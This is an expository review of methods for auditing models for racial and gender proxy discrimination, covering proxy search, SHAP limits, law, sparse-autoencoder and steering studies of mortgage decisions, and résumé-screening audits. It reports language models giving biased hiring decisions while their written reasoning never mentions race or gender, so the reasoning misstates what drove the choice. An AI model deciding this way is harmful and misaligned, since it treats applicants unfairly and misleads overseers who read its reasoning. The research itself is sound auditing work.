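The Communities and Crime data combine census and FBI figures for 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the inputs that measure race directly and those with missing values, which left 90, and trained a regression to predict each community's rate of violent crime. They defined Z as the percentage of residents who are black minus the percentage who are white, so Z describes a community rather than a person. Z has an association of 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the predicted rate, so the model amplifies the relationship.

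With the minimum association set to 0.85, the search found a component that combines 58 inputs and has an influence of 0.34. This component is a better proxy for race than any single input, since the highest association with race for one input is 0.73. The case is milder than that of the 50 weak inputs above, because an auditor checking inputs one by one would very likely have noticed an association of 0.73.

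Another component has an association of only 0.40 but an influence of 14.5. Its standard deviation is 3.8 times that of the predictions, so the rest of the model must cancel most of its variation. This requires a correlation of −0.96 or stronger between the component and the rest of the model. Such cancellation is common in regressions with overlapping inputs. If two inputs are nearly identical, weights of 5 and −4 give almost the same predictions as a single weight of 1, but the term 5X₁ has an influence of about 25.

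A very large influence is therefore poor evidence that race affects the predictions for real communities. The association of 0.65 between the predictions and race is more relevant, but it is still a correlation. To estimate how the predictions would change if only a community's racial make-up changed, an auditor would need a causal model of how race affects the 90 inputs. Yeom and colleagues avoid needing one by treating any association with race as suspect.

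Their method also lets an auditor exempt one input whose use is justified. A proxy is exempt if it stops being a proxy once that input is removed, provided the proxy's association with race isn't much stronger than the input's. This condition is needed because an input unrelated to race can make another input a more accurate measure of race. For example, if X₁ measures race with some error and X₂ equals that error with the sign reversed, X₁ + X₂ measures race exactly.

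In the Communities and Crime model, exempting any one input makes no significant difference because the others still form proxies that are nearly as strong. Removing one of the 50 weak inputs lowers their combined association only from 0.676 to 0.671. In the Chicago model, by contrast, gang membership is more closely associated with race than any other input, and once it is exempt, no remaining component has an association above 0.033. The Chicago model's proxy use is weak, and much of it comes from this one input, so an auditor can debate whether that input is justified.

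### Dividing credit among correlated inputs

An auditor is more likely to reach for SHAP, a widely used method that assigns a Shapley value to each input. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. With d inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S without i, of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Feature i's share is the average change in the expected prediction when i is added to the known inputs, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, a property called completeness.

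The two common ways to calculate v(S) differ in how they fill in the unknown inputs. The interventional version draws them from their overall distribution, regardless of the known inputs, while the observational version draws them from cases that match the known inputs. Suppose a model uses neighbourhood but does not use race, in a city so segregated that each reveals the other exactly. The interventional version gives all the credit to neighbourhood, while the observational version splits it equally between the two. With 50 interchangeable inputs, the observational version would give each 2 per cent.

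Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on the application. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost all uses, arguing that the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the observational version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

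A variable can also get credit for information that another variable already supplies. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which X₁ is random, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise. Once X₃ is known, the other two add nothing. Yet when Shapley values divide the variance that the three variables explain, X₁ gets 11 per cent and X₂ gets 28 per cent, because each adds information when it is considered before X₃. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing such problems requires further complexity, such as causal reasoning.

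*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the interventional share of an input in a linear model as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average. A proxy made of many inputs then appears as many small scores. In the model with 50 weak inputs, if a community is one standard deviation above average on Z, each input's share averages 0.2, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.98, so no single score points to race. The 50 shares together average 10, with noise of 6.9. Adding up the shares within a group of inputs in a linear model therefore reveals the proxy's influence, which is hard to see in the individual scores.

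Adding up the weights of correlated inputs also gives a more stable measure of their influence when a developer retrains the model. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between their estimated weights is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), which is 50 times as large at ρ = 0.99 as at ρ = 0.5. The variance of the sum is proportional to 1/(1 + ρ), which falls by only about a quarter over the same range. When the correlation is high, the data therefore determine the combined weight much more precisely than each input's share of it.

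Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build on this point to prove that chance can decide the outcome of a SHAP audit. Suppose a proxy and a legitimate input are strongly correlated and matter about equally, and the auditor flags the proxy if it ranks higher. Retraining the model with a different random seed then reverses the verdict half the time. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the ranking flipped about 50 per cent of the time when the two inputs had equal effects, and never when their effects were 1.5 and 0.5. The simulations conflict for effects that are closer together. With a difference of 0.3, the flip rate was 40 per cent in one set and zero in another.

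SHAP may still be right about each model despite the instability, since two trained models may really give different weights to the same input. The instability is a problem for an auditor who generalises from one model to others trained in the same way. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting inputs as tied when their scores can't be separated. An auditor of a single deployed model can score the two inputs together.

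### When attribution is no better than guessing

More flexible models have a deeper problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) shows that a test based on attribution scores can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, if the attribution method is complete and linear and the model could be any member of a moderately rich class. Linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, are both complete and linear, and neural networks easily satisfy the condition on the model class.

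For example, suppose a model has one input, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant has a value of 0.75. Model A outputs the input itself. Model B's output rises linearly from −0.5 at 0 to 1 at 0.5, then falls linearly to 0.5 at 1. Both models score this applicant 0.75 and have an average output of 0.5, so completeness requires the attribution to be the difference, 0.25, in both. But a small increase in the input raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. Any rule that predicts the direction of this change from the attribution alone treats both models the same, so improving its accuracy on one reduces its accuracy on the other.

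The theorem concerns the worst case within a class of models. It shows that a SHAP score alone can't rule out that it is misleading, but it doesn't show that SHAP misleads for a typical trained network. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which are too restricted to include anything like model B, since dividing an input's share by its distance from the average gives its weight. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows the models that could have produced the prediction to a less complex set, where complexity is roughly the set's capacity to fit random labels. SHAP is not informative for decision trees in general, but it is if the auditor already knows that the tree is shallow.

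One approach is to score groups of inputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes how to do this with Shapley values by adding or removing each group as a block, so that duplicates within a group can't mask each other's influence. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping by proving that, when features are correlated, the contributions in networks that build a prediction from one contribution per feature must misstate the effect of adding features to certain polynomial functions. The computed minimum error grows exponentially with the number of features.

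Grouping features solves the problem of divided credit, but an auditor still has to know which inputs belong together. For linear models, the search by Yeom and colleagues can find these groups. The impossibility result still applies, since Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features. Model B would be just as misleading if its one input were the total of 50 others.

An auditor does better to test the exact question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once the auditor has defined the task, querying the model repeatedly can succeed where attribution fails. In the example, two queries, at 0.75 and 0.76, are enough to tell model A from model B. For the hiring model, the auditor would change the name and record the output.

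Attribution can also work if the auditor adapts it to a narrower question. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a score near zero across a whole dataset doesn't prove that a model ignores an input. They construct a model whose output clearly varies with an input although the input's SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. This is possible because interventional SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations of inputs outside the data, where the constructed model's outputs cancel the score.

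The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. A score of zero for every possible combination then guarantees that the input has no effect on the output, and a small average score guarantees that its effect is small. But a large score may reflect only combinations that never occur in practice, so the test, like the approximate search for proxies, is more reliable for ruling out an input than for flagging one.

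### Redundant context in language models

Several parts of a language model's prompt may convey the same fact, as when both the college and the clubs on a résumé suggest the applicant's race. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called RISE for such prompts. A part's score is the amount of information it adds about the model's next token when the rest of the prompt is already known, divided by the sum of these amounts over all parts. In the paper's experiments with repeated instructions and overlapping documents, RISE gave more stable explanations than methods that delete or alter parts of the prompt.

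When influence is spread across many features, this stability is misleading. If an instruction appears twice, each copy adds nothing once the other is known, so both get a score of zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage, because repetition can't inflate a score. However, they also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. This conflicts with the first result when the added text is an exact copy, because their formula then reduces the original instruction's score to zero.

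If five lines of a résumé each reveal the applicant's race, each line could score zero even though the model's answer depends on race. The same thing happens with redundant features when an engineer removes them one at a time. An auditor who knows that the lines overlap can avoid this problem by treating all five as one part of the prompt.

### Many-variable proxies in discrimination law

Lawyers draw a similar distinction between a model's capacity to use a proxy and its actual use of one. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) apply it to direct discrimination in European Union law (treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic). They argue that a claimant can succeed by showing that a proxy is "inextricably linked" to the characteristic and that it significantly influenced the outcome. An employer or lender generally can't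 justify direct discrimination, however useful the proxy is for prediction.

British courts interpret the link strictly, requiring everyone whom the criterion disadvantages to have the protected characteristic. In the leading case, *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule treated only men aged 60 to 64 worse than women of the same age, so it was direct discrimination even though it left most men unaffected. The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. It held that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination against religious employees, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

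A proxy can consist of several variables that are harmless on their own. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys. Having attended the school doesn't reveal a person's sex, and neither does being over a certain age, but together they may pick out only men. As of 2024, courts had not settled how complex such a combination could be.

Squared correlation, the measure Yeom and colleagues use, is a poor guide to this legal test. Suppose half the population are men, and a rule disadvantages one man in ten and no women. The rule meets the British standard perfectly, but its squared correlation with sex is only 0.05. Weerts and colleagues find a similar mismatch in a census dataset, where one variable records a person's relationship to the householder. All but one of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" are male, yet the variable as a whole scores only 0.27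 on a 0-to-1 measure of association with sex. To detect proxies that combine several variables, they suggest training a model of the same type as the deployed one to predict the protected characteristic from the candidate inputs. This shows how well such a model could infer the characteristic, but not whether the deployed model does so.

An auditor can show that a model uses a proxy by changing the proxy and recording what happens to the decision. When the proxy consists of many variables, the auditor must know which combinations of values correspond to which social group, which is hard for photographs or free text. Even a measured effect may not be enough in law. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job had she not been a woman, but the tribunal treated her sex as part of the background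 and the breakdown of the relationship as the reason.

The 58-input proxy for race would probably fail the strict test because its association with race, at 0.85, is strong but not exact. A challenge to such a model would more naturally rest on indirect discrimination, where a statistical link can be enough, although the defendant may show that the practice is a proportionate way to meet a legitimate aim. The closest American doctrine is disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about an employer that required a high-school diploma that had little to do with the job.

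Under disparate-impact doctrine, a developer can't always escape liability by adjusting a model's outputs until the racial averages match. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that equal overall results are not a complete defence. Yeom and colleagues describe a policing model whose developer lowers the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the gap in averages disappears. The members whose scores stay the same are no better off, and the model still contains the original formula.

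## Applicant race in mortgage decisions by a language model

A language model has no short list of coefficients to search for racial proxies, but an auditor can easily give it the same application under two names. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did this with mortgage applications and then looked for race inside the model. They found no racial gap in the decisions and no feature that stood for race. But when they took the average difference between the activations for Black and white names and added a large multiple of it to the model's activations, almost all the approvals they tested became denials.

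### A paired audit

The main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer open model that Google trained to follow instructions and avoid stereotyping. The researchers made up 1,500 applications, each with a credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). They gave the model each application twice, once with one of 15 names typical of white Americans and once with one of 15 typical of Black Americans. They blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny, so the decision was whichever of the two had the higher logit. The decision margin is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B".

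The model approved 409 applications (27.27 per cent) under the white names and 407 (27.13 per cent) under the Black names. The two decisions differed in 22 pairs. The model approved only the application with the white name in 12 of these pairs and only the one with the Black name in the other 10. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only these 22 pairs. If race made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would occur about 83 per cent of the time (p = 0.83).

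A high p-value doesn't show that the gap is zero. The estimated gap is (12 − 10)/1,500, or 0.13 percentage points, and its standard error is

√[12 + 10 − (12 − 10)²/1,500] / 1,500 ≈ 0.0031,

or 0.31 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.5 to +0.75 points, where a positive number means that white names do better. At the upper end, a lender would turn down an extra 750 of every 100,000 Black applicants because of their names. With 22 disagreements, the split would have had to reach 17 to 5 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap, the true gap would have to be about 0.9 points.

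The gap could also be larger among borderline applicants, because a very low credit score determines the outcome regardless of the applicant's name. If the name can matter for only one application in ten, an overall gap of 0.75 points means a gap of 7.5 points among those applications.

The model's computation is deterministic, so the change of name caused the change of decision in the 22 pairs. The model's decisions therefore depend at least slightly on the name, but the audit gives no evidence that this dependence favours one race. Swapping one white name for another would show how many decisions change for reasons unrelated to race.

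The margin can reveal effects too small to change a decision. Tripathy and Buckmann found no significant racial difference in the margins either, but their regression compares the two groups after adjusting for the credit details, rather than comparing each application with its twin. This leaves in some variation that pairing would remove.

Even so, the audit would have caught a bias as large as those measured in other mortgage studies. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave commercial models real loan applications with the race changed. When the application stated the applicant's race, the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, approved white applicants 8.5 percentage points more often than identical Black applicants, and 13.3 points more often when credit scores were low. In 1,500 pairs, a gap of 8.5 points would produce about 128 more disagreements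 in one direction than in the other. Bowen and colleagues also found disparities when only the name signalled race. An instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap when race was stated, so a result for one prompt may not hold for another.

The direction of the bias can depend on the question. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, prompted five open models with a scenario in which "a Black man" or "a white man" with a given credit score had walked into a bank for a loan. At low scores, Mistral 7B suggested higher interest rates for the Black applicant but was also more confident about approving him. An audit that measures only approvals would miss the higher interest rates.

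### Searching for a race feature

To look for race inside Gemma, Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the SAEs that Google released for the Gemma 3 models. The network first computes a strength for every feature from the activation vector x, and then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

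f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The function σ sets a feature's strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which the network learns separately for each feature. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a charge of λ for every active feature. Google's version of the charge steers the number of active features towards a target, such as 10, 50 or 150 at a time.

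Tripathy and Buckmann used dictionaries of about 16,000 features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They measured the strength of each feature at the final token, where the model chooses between A and B, and regressed it on the applicant's race, controlling for credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. They then ranked the features by the absolute size of the coefficient on race. Since both versions of an application have the same credit details, this coefficient is the average difference in the feature's strength between applications with Black and white names.

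Some features differed between the two versions, but none of the top-ranked ones had a racial meaning. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest this may be because information about race is distributed across many features, or because a dictionary of 16,000 features is too small to include one for race.

The ranking could also have hidden a race feature because it ignores noise. A feature with large, erratic strengths can outrank one with a small but consistent difference. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error would correct for this. The sum-of-squares test, with a cut-off set by randomly swapping name labels, would then show whether the features collectively encode race.

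Feature labels can mislead too. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied two Gemma 2 models and found a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that often responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. A feature that responds to race in mortgage applications might likewise have a label that doesn't mention race.

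### Distributed encoding or a small dictionary

The penalty on active features makes an SAE prone to missing a diffuse signal. Suppose λ is 1 and race shifts the activations by 5 units in one direction. Omitting the shift would add 25 to the squared error, so a feature that captures it reduces the error by much more than it adds to the penalty. If the same shift is spread equally over 100 perpendicular directions, each part is 0.5 units long and omitting it adds only 0.25. A separate feature for each part would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so training would drop all 100, even though omitting them all adds 25 to the squared error.

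This only happens if the parts vary independently. If the same 100 parts always occurred together, one feature pointing along their sum could capture them all. The dictionary would miss a distributed encoding only if race changed the activations in different ways on different applications, perhaps through the county on one and the income on another.

In Gemma, the average difference between the activations for Black and white names is also small. At layers 24 and 46, its length is about 1 per cent of the activations' length, so its squared length is about 0.01 per cent of theirs. An SAE could therefore leave it out with almost no increase in its reconstruction error.

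Finding a feature for race may depend less on the number of features than on where one looks. Ahsan and Wallace also used dictionaries of about 16,000 features, and found one for race. They took each feature's highest strength anywhere in a patient's hospital notes and trained a classifier to predict race from these values. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to mentions of African Americans. On its own, it ranked a random Black patient above a random white one 63 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 72 per cent in the larger. Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race, so the feature was also responding to other things, including mentions of cocaine and incarceration.

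Although hospital notes differ from mortgage applications and Gemma 2 differs from Gemma 3, a dictionary of this size can contain a race feature. Tripathy and Buckmann might have found one at the tokens of the applicant's name. By the final token, the model may have converted that information into a less recognisable form.

Looking for a race feature in a larger dictionary would be an easy way to test whether the original was too small to include one. Google has released dictionaries of about 64,000, 256,000 and a million features for the four layers that Tripathy and Buckmann examined. In *gemma scope 2 4b it*, its instructions for a smaller Gemma model, Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features.

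Failing to find a feature for race would be less informative than finding one. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work showing that small dictionaries tend to learn general features and large ones more specific features. A large dictionary might therefore have features for particular names but none for race. SAEs trained with identical settings but different random starting weights also learn partly different features, so the auditor should try several.

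Steering with different parts of the racial difference would separate the two explanations more directly. Because the decoder is linear, the average difference μ between the activations for Black and white names splits exactly into two parts:

μ = W_dec(f_B − f_W) + (e_B − e_W).

Here f_B and f_W are the average feature strengths for the two sets of names, and e_B and e_W are the average reconstruction errors. The dictionary captures the first part and misses the second. An experimenter could add each part to the model's activations separately. If the first part has about the same effect on decisions as μ, but only when it includes hundreds of features, the encoding is distributed across features in the dictionary. If only the second part changes decisions, the dictionary lacks the features that matter.

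The strengths have to come from real prompts. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that passing a steering vector such as μ through an SAE gives unreliable results. Such vectors lie outside the range of inputs SAEs are designed for, and they can point in the opposite direction to a feature, but an SAE allows only positive strengths.

### Steering with the average difference

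Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model with the whole of μ. At a given layer, they computed

μ = the average over pairs of (h_B − h_W),

where h_B and h_W are the activations at the final token for the Black and white versions of an application. They then ran the model again with the activations at that layer changed to

h + αμ.

A positive α moves the activations towards those for Black names, and a negative α moves them towards those for white names. At α = 1, the change equals the average difference the names themselves make. The researchers tried magnitudes of α between 5 and 40 in each direction.

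The test used 100 random pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applications under white names and 31 under Black names. Steering the 32 white-name approvals towards the Black names had little effect in the early and late layers, but between layers 18 and 24, a dose of 40 turned almost all of them into denials. The other three combinations of starting decision and steering direction produced far fewer changes.

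| Starting decision | Steered towards | Result | Result if μ simply lowers the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black names | Nearly all become denials | Denials |
| Black name, approved | White names | Few changes | No change |
| White name, denied | Black names | Few changes | No change |
| Black name, denied | White names | Few changes | Approvals |

Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as an asymmetric latent bias. But three of the four results are expected if adding μ lowers the margin and subtracting μ raises it. Only the last row is surprising, and it may reflect how far each application was from the boundary. The denied applications include some with very low credit scores, which may need a much larger shift to change the decision than the approvals did. To test for a real asymmetry, the researchers would have to compare approvals and denials with margins of similar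 size.

The second row does support the paper's argument, because it shows that the direction of the change matters. Adding and subtracting μ changes the activations by the same distance, so if any large disturbance made the model deny loans, steering Black-name approvals towards the white names should have produced denials too.

Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also showed no racial gap in approvals or margins, and their average racial difference grew from layer to layer. In Qwen, steering was again lopsided, but it worked best on applications with Black names, and in later layers than in Gemma. In Llama, steering didn't reliably change decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, so the model was no longer giving a coherent answer.

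The reversal in Qwen makes it harder to interpret μ as a stereotype about Black borrowers. The vector contains everything that differs on average between two lists of 15 names, including perceived class and spelling, and a dose of 40 magnifies all of it.

### Dose and length

The steering results show that the difference between the two sets of names can be used to change the model's decisions, but not that the model uses race when it decides on ordinary applications. That depends on the effect at the natural dose, which the paired audit effectively tests. If an approval has a margin of 2 logits, the effect of steering is linear, and it takes a dose of 40 to reach the decision boundary, then a natural dose of 1 would lower the margin by only 0.05 logits.

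Tripathy and Buckmann argue that the model retains a strong racial signal and suppresses its influence on the decision. They point out that the length of μ grows from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the penultimate one. But the activations grow too, and μ is about 1 per cent of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46.

In the final layer, the length of μ drops to about 8. The researchers interpret this as a fail-safe, but it may simply result from the software library they used, Hugging Face Transformers, which normally returns the last layer's activations after a final rescaling step. That step would shrink all the activations, not only the racial difference.

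Their other argument comes from steering across layers. They took μ from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24, where the model is sensitive to steering. Adding ten times the layer-46 vector turned all 32 approvals into denials, a stronger effect than adding ten times layer 24's own vector. They conclude that the later layers amplify a racial signal that remains relevant to the decision.

But the researchers compared equal multiples of vectors that can differ greatly in length, and they report no adjustment for this. Adding 40 times the layer-24 vector also turned nearly all the approvals into denials. If the layer-46 vector is four times as long, adding 10 times that vector is an equally large change. The layer-46 vector may therefore be more effective only because it is longer. A fair comparison of the directions would scale both vectors to the same length and include random vectors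 of that length as a control.

Even a fair comparison would provide little evidence about what the late layers do in ordinary use. In the unmodified model, information never flows from layer 46 back to layer 24 at the same token, so this experiment creates a path that the model doesn't have. Steering at layer 46 itself has little effect on the decision.

The placebo test has the same problem with length. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same race. The resulting vectors were much shorter than μ, and equal multiples of them changed far fewer decisions. The difference in length is good evidence that the activations encode something that distinguishes the two lists of names. The difference in effect adds less evidence, because a vector one tenth as long changes the activations one tenth as much at the same multiple.

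A better test of suppression would copy the entire final-token state at layer 24 from the Black version of an application into the white version, which keeps the change to a size that occurs naturally. If this lowered the margin but swapping the name in the input did not, another part of the model would have to be offsetting the effect. If neither changed the margin, there would be no effect to suppress.

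Cook and Kazinnik used similar steering to reduce a racial gap rather than create one. Their control vectors narrowed the gap in loan terms by about a third on average, and by up to 70 per cent. Unlike Gemma, their models had a measured gap before any steering.

### Removing features to reduce bias

Ahsan and Wallace also began by measuring the effect of race. They added "African-American" or "white" to otherwise identical patient notes and asked two Gemma 2 models about the risk of particular conditions, and about pain medication in a set of medical scenarios. Race changed the log odds of a yes answer by 0.15 to 0.51 in absolute value across all five combinations of task and model. The changes were statistically significant in a paired test, although the largest task had only 437 notes.

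The researchers then set all the race features they could find to zero (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger). This left the racial gap unchanged in three of the five cases and narrowed it by only 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. Removing race features from five layers at once worked no better. Strengthening the main race feature, however, raised the share of patients that the models considered at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger.

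Removing this feature also worked on a simpler task, in which the smaller model wrote fictional case histories of cocaine abuse. The share of patients who were Black fell from 88 to 46 per cent. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more dispersed, and more entangled with clinical concepts, in realistic tasks. The models encoded and used race on those tasks, but the features that most clearly represented race accounted for little of its effect.

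In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) compared two ways of choosing which features to remove. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or occupations and asked it to label each item as Black, white, Asian or Hispanic. They treated recognising the race a name suggests as a legitimate skill, and assigning races to occupations as stereotyping. They wanted to reduce the stereotyping without harming the recognition.

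One ranking was based on how strongly a feature's strength correlated with a racial label, much as in Tripathy and Buckmann's regression. The other used attribution, which estimates how much the log probability of the model's answer would change if the feature were zero. Shan and Mueller calculated this estimate in a similar way to attribution patching, but averaged the gradient over several steps between zero and the feature's actual strength. They took the top 100 features per layer from each ranking and set them to zero.

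The measure of stereotyping is the sum of P(c) log[P(c)/R(c)] over the four labels, where P(c) is the share of the time the model chose label c for an occupation and R(c) is one quarter. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the model chooses all four labels equally often and 2 if it always chooses the same one. The table shows averages over occupations after removing features chosen on the name task.

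| Features removed | Accuracy on names | Stereotyping of occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Top 100 by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Top 100 by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Features in both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Features in the attribution list only | 93.1% | 0.615 |

Removing the attribution features reduced stereotyping by 34 per cent, while removing the correlation features increased it by 24 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction came from removing features that appeared only in the attribution list. The features that best tracked race were therefore not those that contributed most to the stereotyping. This weakens any inference from the absence of a race feature in the mortgage study, which also ranked features by their association with race. Ranking them by their effect on the approval margin might give a different list.

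The attribution features had no obvious connection to race. Among the features they interpreted, Shan and Mueller found some that responded to dates and numbers and others that responded to computer code or scientific terms. They suggest that the model uses signs of formal or technical language as a proxy for competence, which it associates with certain groups. The features might instead help the model produce answers in general, in which case removing them would also lower the stereotyping score by making the model's choice of label more random. Accuracy on names fell by only two points, which counts against this explanation. Removing an equally influential set of features chosen for an unrelated task would test it more directly.

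In most layers, the top 100 features accounted for 75 to 85 per cent of the total absolute attribution, so the effect was fairly concentrated within each layer. But Shan and Mueller removed features from every second layer, about 2,000 in total. An auditor who calls the effect concentrated needs to specify whether they mean within one layer or across the whole model.

Correlation was a better guide than attribution in at least one task, assigning education levels to occupations. Removing the top attribution features moved the model's answers 75.5 per cent further from official American statistics, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost every occupation. Removing the correlation features brought the answers 30.7 per cent closer.

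The choice of ranking mattered less on Winogender, a set of sentences in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 sentences that contradict a gender stereotype, removing attribution features raised accuracy from 69.6 to 79.6 per cent, but all the other methods reached at least 78.3 per cent.

The reduction in racial stereotyping also depended on the prompt format. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every method of removing race features made the model worse at recognising names and increased its racial stereotyping of occupations.

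## Race and gender bias in résumé screening

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in résumé screening, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage decisions showed no racial gap. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias by editing activations along one direction for race and one for gender at each layer. If the edit changed nothing else that matters, the effect of race must pass through those directions, even if no single feature carries much of it.

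### A gap that appears in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information-technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked a language model whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. One instruction explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. The results below are averages over the four instructions.

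The four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested had racial gaps of about 2 points or less when the prompt gave little context. The researchers then added text about company culture from the careers pages of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. In some runs they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. With the Meta text, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps that emerged favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men, and they persisted when the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from the Meta text.

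When the prompt included the Meta text, asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasoning with keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity. In one pair, the reasoning for both versions mentioned the same military background and unpolished résumé, but these were grounds for rejection only when the candidate was a white man. Reading the reasoning would not have revealed the bias, though particular sentences in it may still account for part of the effect.

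The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Karvonen and Marks combine the four anti-bias instructions as if they were independent samples, but all four use the same résumés. If the errors were perfectly correlated across the four instructions, the true standard error would be twice the reported one. An error of that size matters little for a gap of 11 points, but more for the small gaps that remain after the edit.

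### Audits from 2026

Later audits mostly agree on the direction of the bias but find smaller gaps. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same résumés, including four that Karvonen and Marks had tested. An automated system proposed possible biases, edited the résumés to test each one, and discarded any that the model often cited as a reason for its decision. It found racial bias in five models and gender bias in five, in the same direction as before, with gaps of 3 to 5 points. The models reasoned before answering, which may explain the smaller gaps. Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open than the others, mentioning one race-related concept in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1.

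In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings, without telling the models to avoid bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. The thirteen newer models either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names by at most 3.01 points. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for either race or gender. Double-digit gaps therefore seem to depend on particular models and prompts.

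The direction of bias can also differ between countries. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models in a Singapore setting, found that résumés suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian women. The résumés were anonymised, but languages and hobbies still gave clues to ethnicity and gender.

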